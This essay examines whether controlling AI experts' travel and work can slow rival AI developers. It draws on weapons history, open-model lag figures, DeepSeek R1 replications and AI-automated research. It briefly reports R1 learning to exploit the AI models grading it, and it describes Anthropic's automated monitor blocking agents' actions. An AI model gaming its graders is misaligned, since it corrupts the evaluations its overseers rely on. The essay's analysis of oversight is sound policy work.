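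The trial was too small to settle how much the models help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but at the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. The models are more than a year old, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case. But the trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and nobody had to join the separate tasks into a complete project.

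The internet-only group is at least as informative for oversight of experts. Five people in it with almost no experience completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a mentor. In the same group, 55% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 69% of the group that had language models. The researchers had expected this task to be difficult because people usually learn sterile technique from someone beside them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Video seems able to teach some physical skill that written protocols leave out, so contact with an expert is less necessary than it was when Collins visited his laser builders.

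### When unwritten skill kept rivals back

Physical processes were an obstacle in every case where skill caused a long delay, because materials can behave unexpectedly for reasons that nobody has identified. One British group built what it took to be an exact copy of a working TEA laser, but could not get the copy to work and gave up. Buying the finished product avoids the problem, and one British laboratory bought a laser from a Canadian manufacturer after its own attempt failed. Buying production equipment helps less. Iraq obtained key nuclear equipment abroad, but Mackenzie and Spinardi note that the country needed time to learn to operate it. By its defeat in the Gulf War, Iraq had not solved the problems of producing fissile material or designing a weapon.

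Slow feedback makes the delay longer, because people who can test ideas quickly can use trial and error in place of the judgement they lack. Laser builders could switch the laser on and see whether it worked. The novices in the 2025 trial had unlimited attempts and got their DNA sequencing results within 24 hours. Bomb designers relied on nuclear tests, and many dreaded having to certify weapons by computer simulation alone.

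Work that needs a large team is harder for rivals to copy, because no single recruit or spy knows everything. Klaus Fuchs could describe the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union, but he could not pass on the practical skills of about 3,000 technical staff. Work that three people can do on paper doesn't have this protection.

Secrecy lengthened the delay in the laser case. The Canadian laboratory had a working TEA laser for two years before it told anyone, and competition then kept the British universities apart. Even after Collins told them who else was working on the problem, they arranged no new contacts. Secrecy also harms the programme it protects, as it did with the divided weapons teams Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described. Part of its advantage comes from withholding things that experts could easily explain, and one detailed article or one employee who changes sides can end that part.

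## How long unwritten skill holds back rivals in AI

AI developers work mainly with software, so a rival who obtains working code can run it without knowing why it works, a shortcut the laser builders of 1971 did not have. Freely downloadable models now match the leading AI systems within months on most measures. Unwritten skill accounts for only part of that delay, because the developers of these models also tend to have less computing power. They can shorten the delay by learning from the leading models' outputs.

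### What frontier teams know that papers leave out

The scarcest skill is probably judging which results from small experiments will hold at larger scale. Scher cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google, who observed that many ideas do well in small tests but scale poorly. Researchers learn to spot such ideas by watching them fail in large runs, which few people outside the biggest companies have had the chance to do.

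Large training runs also go wrong in ways that someone has to diagnose. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model, gives several examples. A setting called the clip ratio limits how far one training step can change the model's choice of words. Setting it too low made the model learn less, and setting it too high could make training unstable. In the final stage, the researchers had to make the model's answers less random, because the earlier setting produced incoherent ones. They also found that R1 could learn to exploit the AI models that graded some of its answers, so they used those grades only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps.

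Preparing data takes patience more than brilliance. For example, DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites that keep their test cases private. The researchers used an earlier DeepSeek model to write programs that generated new tests. They threw out any test that a correct solution failed, then chose tests from the remainder that exposed faulty solutions.

Reinforcement learning also needs environments, which are tasks with a way to score each attempt. DeepSeek scored mathematics by checking final answers and code by running it, but left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to grade. Software engineering tasks took so long to evaluate that DeepSeek used little reinforcement learning on them, and R1 was not much better at them than the company's previous model.

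Six of R1's 18 core contributors worked on the system that ran its training across many chips. Their work included keeping chips busy while the longest answers finished and making extra copies of the most heavily used parts of the model. DeepSeek credits other people with the algorithm, the mathematics tasks and the programming tasks, which suggests that much of the skill was held by the team rather than by any one person.

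All these examples come from what DeepSeek eventually wrote down in a much fuller version of the paper it had released with the model. They leave out skills that nobody has described and most of those at closed companies such as OpenAI.

### Which conditions from weapons history apply

The long delays in the laser and weapons cases came mainly from physical material that behaved unexpectedly, a problem AI does not have. Code is also easy to study, since a newcomer can change one line and run it again. Feedback is fast wherever a computer can score the result.

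An early example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

The scale of AI training, however, holds rivals back. A full training run is slow and expensive, so developers cannot use trial and error as freely as the laser builders did. Epoch AI points out that even a company that instantly understood a rival's methods might need three months to train a new model. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that even with copying, they have to find out for themselves what works.

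Frontier work also takes sizeable teams, though they are small compared with the one at Los Alamos. Zegart and Johnston (2025) report in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that DeepSeek listed 194 contributors to R1 and OpenAI listed 265 authors on the safety report for its o1 model. Not all contributors do technical work. Of those credited on DeepSeek's earlier V3 model, 148 worked in research and engineering, and most of the others labelled data or handled business and compliance.

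### How far open models lag

Researchers usually measure the delay by taking the best open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and finding how much earlier a closed model reached the same score. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

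*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes a similar comparison for cyberattack skills only. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second result less, because it has fewer tests of this kind, and warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities.

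The table adds two figures from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its findings.

| Measure | Models or date | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber only | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, cyber only | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
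| Epoch AI, cyber only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures may understate how far open models lag behind. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. The gap was almost twice as large on the private benchmarks, though that result may be somewhat too high because outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly. If Epoch AI's index understates the gap by the same factor, the true lag is closer to eight months than four.

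A model that matches another's test scores also may not be usable for the same work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, however well it did on tests. But they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, from the summer of 2026, can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

None of these figures isolates the effect of unwritten skill. Lack of computing power delays even a team that knows everything its rival knows, and in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A team that knows less can shorten its lag by training its model on a stronger model's answers, which AI companies loosely call distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens,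 or word fragments, this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Its rough guess is that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold.

Distillation may work less well for the hardest tasks. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. Companies that rely on distillation still have to build their own reinforcement learning environments.

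Leaks and job changes also pass on the unwritten skill itself. Today's lag therefore reflects how freely researchers gossip and change employers, which is fairly freely. If a government stopped both, the lag would probably grow, but nobody has measured by how much.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1 and its copies

The clearest evidence on unwritten skill comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. The company said that reinforcement learning was central but did not publish its training method. Rivals still knew that the approach worked, and Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first.

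DeepSeek released R1 four months later, in January 2025. Earlier models had taken longer to match. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models needed more than a year to catch up with GPT-4.

DeepSeek had a head start, however. In early 2024 its researchers had published group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the learning method that R1 used. In December 2024 the company released V3, the model on which it built R1. Four of R1's core contributors had also been core contributors to an earlier DeepSeek paper, so the team did not have to learn to work together.

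GRPO itself is simple. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and a program gives each a reward *r*. The method then calculates an advantage for each answer:

*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the words in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, within the limit set by the clip ratio.

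Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo of DeepSeek showed that this was enough to produce long chains of reasoning, even without human examples to imitate. During training, their experimental model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Some of OpenAI's knowledge may have reached DeepSeek through the web. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI models, but DeepSeek denies adding any on purpose.

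DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of its method, but not everything needed to repeat the work. About two months later, on 17 March 2025, researchers from the Chinese company ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong released *DAPO* (2025), an open reproduction of part of that work. They started with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba on which DeepSeek had also tried its method. DeepSeek had scored 47 on the AIME with this model, but the researchers scored only 30 with a plain version of GRPO.

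This comparison isolates the effect of missing know-how better than the lag figures do, because the starting model, basic method and test were the same. The team suspected that DeepSeek had left out critical details. It studied where its own run went wrong, then made five changes, one after another.

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 |
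| Let unlikely words gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Give every word equal weight, even in long answers | 42 |
| Skip questions that the model always or never gets right | 50 |
| DeepSeek's own result | 47 |

The last change gave the largest gain, and its benefit follows from the formula. If all 16 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The size of each gain may depend on the order in which the team added the changes.

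The ByteDance team's second change was to raise the upper limit of the clip ratio from the usual 0.2 to 0.28. At 0.2, one step can raise the probability of an unlikely word from 1% to at most 1.2%, so the model soon stops trying new approaches. DeepSeek later reported in a fuller paper that it had used 10. The two teams had noticed the same problem but solved it differently, much as British scientists built a bomb that differed from the American one.

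The ByteDance team published its code and its 17,000 training questions, so later developers could start from a score of 50. Many other groups were also trying to reproduce DeepSeek's results. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of these replications, reports that some achieved comparable performance with open data, although DeepSeek had never fully released its implementation details.

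Still, *DAPO* is weak evidence about beginners. ByteDance is a large AI company with experienced staff, and its team reproduced a result only in mathematics, on a medium-sized model. That model scored 50, far below the 77.9 that R1-Zero achieved using the much larger V3. The team also didn't need the skill to train a language model from scratch, because it started with one that Alibaba's engineers had trained and anyone could download.

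### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

DeepSeek's example suggests that researchers can gain unwritten skill without working or studying in an American laboratory. In a study for the Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers and found affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 had only been at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

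In the Hoover Institution's June 2026 update, the pool had grown to 356 authors. The share with wholly Chinese careers was almost unchanged, at 145 of 271, or 53.5%. But only ten of the 31 people who had worked on all seven papers had wholly Chinese careers. Experience abroad may therefore matter more at the centre of the company than the overall share suggests.

The data probably overstate foreign ties. They come from OpenAlex, a catalogue of publications that can mix up people with the same name. Zegart and Johnston list Peiyi Wang, whom DeepSeek credits with helping to create R1-Zero, among those who went to the United States and stayed. They also list Boston Children's Hospital as a current employer of a DeepSeek author. Such mistakes would more often add foreign jobs to Chinese careers than remove them, so the true share of staff trained entirely in China may well be higher.

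Institutional histories also can't show who taught whom. A researcher who spent a year at an American university may not have worked on large models there, and someone who never left China could have learned from a colleague who had. DeepSeek's record is better evidence that a stable group can build the skill through its own projects. The company was founded in 2023 and published R1 less than two years later.

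### Whether skill travels in people or in files

One view is that the most valuable knowledge spreads only when the people who have it move. Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, said in a June 2026 report on tighter visa and travel rules that "what stops moving is the tacit layer". ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) excerpts the report. Companies appear to share this view, since they pay very large sums to hire researchers from one another. Chinese companies also still use compute for experiments, which fits this view because readers can rarely learn from a paper which of their own ideas will fail.

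The opposing view is that code, papers and downloadable models soon contain whatever skill a follower needs. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports, second-hand, that some people explain the progress of Chinese laboratories this way: DeepSeek releases a strong base model, and the others catch up by improving it in the later stages of training. On this account, one skilled team that publishes its work can supply a whole country, and a rival need never hire its members.

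The evidence suggests that unwritten skill does not hold back expert rivals for long when they are trying to catch up. They soon overcame both OpenAI's secrecy and the gaps in DeepSeek's paper. But publications describe advances that developers have already made, and people with experience of large training runs are still valuable for deciding what to try next. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important innovations, including the Transformer and reasoning models, though that could reflect their computing power as much as their staff.

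Oversight of experts would therefore do little to slow followers if the experts remained free to publish. Scher's catalogue of verification methods includes review of sensitive research before publication, which would partly address this problem. Any review of a model would have to come before its release, because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. Withholding open models would be a considerable loss, since outside researchers use them for safety work and defenders can run them privately.

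Some companies may publish less anyway. Alibaba has recently kept more of its models closed, and Meta, once the best-known advocate of open models, has wavered. But after R1, Baidu released a model openly, citing DeepSeek's example.

### If the method for brain-like AI were short and published

Brain-like AI of the kind Byrnes expects would remove most of the remaining obstacles to copying. If one gaming graphics card were enough, nobody would need experience with large clusters, and thousands of people could test different settings at once. If the inventors published working code, rivals might need little more than the time it takes to download and train the system.

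A published description without code would delay people for longer. GRPO is also short enough to write on one page, yet an expert team at ByteDance that followed it fell 17 points short at first. A brain-like method would probably have its own sensitive settings, and its inventors might not explain how they chose the tasks or surroundings the system learned from. But the ByteDance team closed the gap within about two months, using a much larger model than a gaming card could train. Experiments that need little computing power should make such repairs faster.

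The delay would be longer if early versions needed large clusters, as Byrnes's critic expects. Experience with scaling would then matter again, and rivals might take months to catch up, as they do with language models.

A company with 200 engineers would need only about two months for the last step to superintelligence, even at Byrnes's upper figure of 30 person-years, if the engineers could divide the work efficiently.

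## What remains of the bottleneck when AI systems do the research

The headcounts and delays discussed so far assume that people do the research, which Scher argues could soon change. While people drive AI research, a project needs both experts and computing power, so a government can stop it by withholding either. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable enough model. Watching researchers would then achieve little, and controlling chips would matter more because they would also run the AI systems doing the research.

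AI systems would also be harder to find than the people they replaced. Anyone with a model's weights can easily copy it, and small models run on consumer hardware. But Scher expects fewer legal and moral objections to intensive monitoring of software than of people. Anthropic already monitors its own AI agents, which carry out work in many steps with little supervision. About 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000, a level of scrutiny few researchers would accept for their own work.

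### How much of the research AI systems do

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI does none of the work, to AL5, where AI works without people. Mint reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

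The company derived these figures from internal records such as Slack messages, so outsiders cannot easily check them. The figures also measure how much work AI does, which may differ from how important that work is. A company could automate 90% of its tasks and still depend on a few people for the rest.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents still often needed help with shorter tasks. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

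By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, but very little of their output was high-level planning. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

Agents now provide some of the help that colleagues used to give each other. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Diagnosing a faulty experiment is the sort of skill that Collins's laser builders had to learn from one another. If a model has acquired this skill, anyone who copies the weights gets at least part of it. OpenAI's agents probably also benefit from the company's code and records, however.

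The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks interviewing Anthropic's staff and studying its data, including scores for unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

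CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR guessed AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the 1.9 figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes all developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions partly on the grounds that the details could give rivals a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, knowing how to organise research by AI systems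 has become a scarce skill, and the people who have it would be important to oversee for as long as it stays secret.

In August, Anthropic had been more cautious, describing research in its risk report as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast as without it, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is compatible with METR's estimate, which compares Anthropic's rate of progress with its past rate. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the past rate, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times the past rate, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI was already helping before October 2025.

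### Where agents still fail

Agents do much worse when no program can score their answers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented chips. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' answers as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

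The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People had to fix only one bug, which was in the software that ran the agents. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed the collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

The agents' main weakness was judgement. Their first ideas resembled the authors', but the agents abandoned these ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, often for reasons that the human reviewers later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have changed their approach. Neither agent spent even half of its model budget.

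Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the answers and may have preferred their own approach to the questions. Newer models may do better than Opus 4.8, although OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions.

It is also unclear how much frontier development depends on such open-ended research. Much of frontier development may consist of improving a measurable score, and agents have already beaten human experts at some such tasks, including optimising small language models. The case for overseeing people is therefore strongest where progress depends on choosing a good question or recognising a dead end.

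### Multiplying experts and replacing them

Automation could make experts unnecessary, but it may make each expert more important well before then. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's previous risk report partly for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

The work that humans still do limits the gain from AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but METR found that the pace of model improvement only about doubled. Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled this kind of bottleneck. If half of a researcher's time originally went to work other than coding, and nobody can skip that work, even instant coding would at most double the researcher's output.

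Suppose a research task takes an expert 2,000 hours, or about a year, with 1,500 hours spent on engineering and 500 on choosing ideas, designing experiments and interpreting results. Suppose also that a secret project has enough compute for 20 such tasks a year. If each task still needs *h* hours of expert time, one expert can finish 2,000/*h* tasks a year, and the project needs 20 × *h*/2,000 experts.

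| What AI does | Expert hours per task | Tasks per expert per year | Experts needed for 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 80% of the engineering | 800 | 2.5 | 8 |
| All the engineering | 500 | 4 | 5 |
| All the engineering and 90% of the judgement | 50 | 40 | 1, working half-time |
| Everything | 0 | No expert needed | 0 |

Without AI, the project loses one task a year for each expert that a government keeps away. When AI does all the engineering, the project loses four. When a single part-time expert supplies the remaining judgement, losing that person stops the project. Each expert therefore matters more as AI takes over more of the work, but once AI does all of it, keeping experts away has no effect.

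Small projects are also harder to prevent. If AI did three-quarters of the work of a 200-person frontier team, the project would need only 50 people. To prevent it, a government would have to keep more than 99% of the pool of 5,000 in approved jobs, up from 96%. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers it possible that companies of 100 people will do the work of 10,000 or more. At that ratio, two people could do the work of the 200-person team.

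Today's agents are probably closest to the middle of the table. They did all the engineering for two academic studies, but OpenAI's staff still often have to help them with a day's work.

AI may already be replacing junior researchers. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* If companies hire fewer beginners, fewer people will learn judgement by working beside experienced researchers. A list of experts would then go out of date more slowly, but only because fewer people were becoming experts.

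The period in which oversight of experts is most useful could be short. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that can choose what to investigate and run the experiments with less supervision. OpenAI might miss that target. If OpenAI meets it, a government that began now and took two years to set up a register of experts would finish after AI had started to supply the judgement that made them worth registering.

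### Capable open models on unmonitored chips

Compute control would become effective again only if governments could find the chips. A company that runs its own model can check customers' requests and refuse to help with prohibited research, but nobody can impose those checks on a model that someone has downloaded and runs privately. Since open models trail closed ones by months, an open model able to replace researchers could follow the first closed one within a year, unless governments prevented its release.

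Small studies would be easy to hide. Each agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested used less than $1,500 of model time, and the experiments took hundreds of hours on rented chips, far too little to stand out. A single server is enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, and it could run both the experiments and a small enough AI researcher, though not at full speed.

Larger programmes would be more visible. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. For 200 researchers working 250 days a year, that comes to between $30 million and $350 million. These sums exceed the cost of the hardware time. They also cover agents that help people, so fully automated research could cost more or less. But they suggest that a project as productive as a frontier company would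 need a substantial number of chips just to run its AI researchers.

Governments would therefore still struggle to prevent early discoveries, and they could no longer compensate by watching the discoverers. They would have to control the models as well. Scher considers limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data, so that it never becomes good enough to automate AI research. This would hurt developers commercially, because coding is one of the main things customers pay for. Evaluators would also find it hard to verify that such a model was safe, because they cannot yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do.

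Governments could instead allow capable models but prevent their weights from spreading. Scher doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced state. Restrictions on particular models would also leave chips free for other research. After OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models in August 2026, computing power allocated to Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59% in a week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline.

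People may remain important for longer in research on brain-like AI. If Byrnes is right about the limits of language models, these models may also lack the judgement to find a brain-like method. The scientists who could find it would then remain the bottleneck until one of them succeeded. Language models would still do much of the scientists' engineering, so a lone neuroscientist could test ideas that once took a group to test.

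If he is wrong, frontier AI systems could search for the method themselves. They would probably do this first in large data centres, where governments can still see and restrict the chips. Once comparable systems could run on unmonitored hardware, neither overseeing experts nor controlling computing power would work, because an AI system could discover the method without human experts and the resulting model could be trained on a gaming graphics card.

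## Travel and residence controls on scientists in the Soviet Union and China

As long as AI research depends on human judgement, a government can try to keep researchers where it can watch them. The Soviet Union did this with its weapons scientists by controlling where they lived, what they read and whether they went abroad. Since 2025 China has applied much milder controls to its AI industry.

### How the Soviet controls worked

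Soviet citizens needed a permit to live in a particular city, which allowed the government to close cities. From the 1940s it set up ten closed cities for the nuclear weapons programme, left them off public maps and gave them code names, such as Arzamas-16 for what is now Sarov. Troops guarded the fences, and visitors needed a pass. Until the mid-1950s, most residents could not leave even for a holiday.

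About 750,000 people lived in the ten cities by the early 1990s. Only Sarov and Snezhinsk had weapons design laboratories, while the other cities produced plutonium, enriched uranium or built warheads. Robert Gates, then CIA director, estimated in January 1992 that perhaps one or two thousand people in the former Soviet Union could design a nuclear weapon. The government had therefore enclosed hundreds of people for every designer, including teachers, shop workers and children. Enclosing everyone was expensive, but it meant officials didn't have to decide exactly who counted as an expert.

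Closed cities suited work that depended on reactors and enrichment plants. AI researchers can use a data centre hundreds of kilometres away, so they have no comparable practical reason to live in one place.

Many institutes in ordinary cities also did secret work. Each had a "first department", a security office that answered to the KGB. It kept the secret documents, recorded who borrowed them and helped decide who could travel. Staff received one of three grades of access, for information that was secret, top secret or "of special importance". A higher grade meant a more thorough background check and usually less chance of going abroad. Travel controls alone would not have kept secrets out of journals. The institute also had to certify that a scientist's article contained no secrets before a journal could print it.

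Anyone leaving the Soviet Union needed an exit visa. A scientist invited to a foreign conference needed a character reference signed by the institute's director, its Communist Party secretary and its trade union. Party officials then reviewed the application. The biologist Zhores Medvedev described the procedure in a book published in the West in 1971. Families often had to stay behind, which gave the traveller a strong reason to return.

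Soviet officials could refuse scientists permission to emigrate because they knew secrets, even ones they had last seen years before. Alexander Lerner, a specialist in automatic control, applied to leave for Israel in 1971 and received permission only in 1988.

The government also made staying attractive by giving the closed cities better-stocked shops, newer flats and higher pay than most Soviet towns. Many residents opposed removing the fences after 1991.

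### What the controls prevented and what they cost

As far as historians know, no leading Soviet nuclear weapons designer defected during the Cold War. The controls probably helped prevent defections, but many designers also lived well and believed they were protecting their country.

Secrets got out despite these controls. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar institute, photographed thousands of pages for the CIA between 1979 and 1985 without ever going abroad. He borrowed documents from the first department and took them home at lunchtime.

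Approved travel also gave scientists a chance to defect. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Leningrad institute in the secret biological weapons programme, defected to Britain during an official trip to France in 1989. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such weapons, but he revealed that its programme was far larger than Western governments had thought.

The controls also isolated scientists whose work had little to do with weapons. Sergei Novikov won the Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics, in 1970, and Grigory Margulis won it in 1978. The Soviet government let neither of them attend the ceremony. Novikov had signed a letter supporting a detained dissident, and his case shows how officials could use travel permission to punish disloyalty as well as to protect secrets.

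Isolation wasted some of Soviet scientists' effort but did not stop them from making discoveries. In the early 1970s, Leonid Levin in Moscow and Stephen Cook in Toronto independently found the same founding result in research on which problems computers can solve efficiently. Nobody can say precisely how much Soviet science lost through isolation, because poor equipment and political interference, such as the suppression of genetics, also harmed it.

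### Russian rules since 1991

After the Soviet collapse, the closed cities soon lost their privileges, and wage payments there fell months behind. In October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of the Snezhinsk laboratory, killed himself when he could not pay his staff. By then foreign governments were paying former weapons scientists to do civilian work. The nuclear cities remain closed under a 1992 law, and outsiders need permission to enter.

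Russia dropped the general exit visa but kept limits on people who know secrets. Under a 1996 law, people with access to the two highest grades of secret information can be banned from foreign travel for up to five years after they last saw such information. A government commission can extend the ban to a total of ten years. Since December 2023, people under such a ban have had to hand in their passports within five days of learning of the ban.

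The European Court of Human Rights ruled against one of these bans in 2011, in a case brought by a retired officer named Soltysyak. It reasoned that travel bans had made sense when the Soviet state also controlled letters and contact with foreigners, but that by 2011 a person could reveal a secret without going abroad.

This objection is strong for secrets that fit in a document but weaker for tacit knowledge. An AI researcher could explain a training method to a rival in a video call, but would be much more useful as a colleague who could diagnose failed training runs. A travel ban still protects less in AI than in weapons manufacturing, because an AI researcher can do much of a colleague's work remotely.

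### China's first steps and the Manus case

Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) notes that most Chinese citizens can travel freely, unlike at the height of the Cold War. Senior officials and state company executives with access to confidential information have long been exceptions. Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* also lists nuclear scientists and prominent university researchers, whose families face similar limits. Officials have recently begun to restrict staff at private companies, which employ much of China's best AI talent.

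The first reported step came in March 2025, when Beijing advised AI executives to avoid travelling to the United States because it was concerned about data leaks, technology theft and poaching of staff, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* says that some AI engineers also had to report foreign trips but could still make them.

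A year later the authorities stopped Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, the co-founders of Manus, from leaving China. Manus, which makes an AI agent, began in China in 2022 but soon moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying the company, for about $2 billion according to press reports.

China's Commerce Ministry said in January that it would check whether the sale complied with laws on export control, technology transfer and overseas investment. In March, China's economic planning agency summoned the two founders to Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave the country. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* took this account from the Financial Times, which cited three unnamed people. Nobody had brought charges at that point.

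The government's action against the sale is better documented, because the planning agency announced on 27 April that the parties had to undo it. In August the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the travel ban now that Manus had cancelled the deal, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). The Chinese state media outlet Global Times reports in *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* that Manus was independent again by September, with its founders still in charge.

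This sequence suggests the ban was mainly a way to pressure the company. Keeping two founders in China could not bring back the core team, which had already moved to Singapore. The ban also worked only because the founders, who lived in Singapore, went to Beijing when the agency summoned them.

### Exit approval for private AI staff

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported, citing unnamed sources, that some people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before going abroad. Reuters said in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report.

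Officials reportedly choose people by their importance to China's AI ambitions, not by employer or job title alone. According to Business Today (2026), the list includes start-up founders and senior researchers as well as executives. The authorities have published no criteria, so engineers may not know that the rule applies to them until an official tells them.

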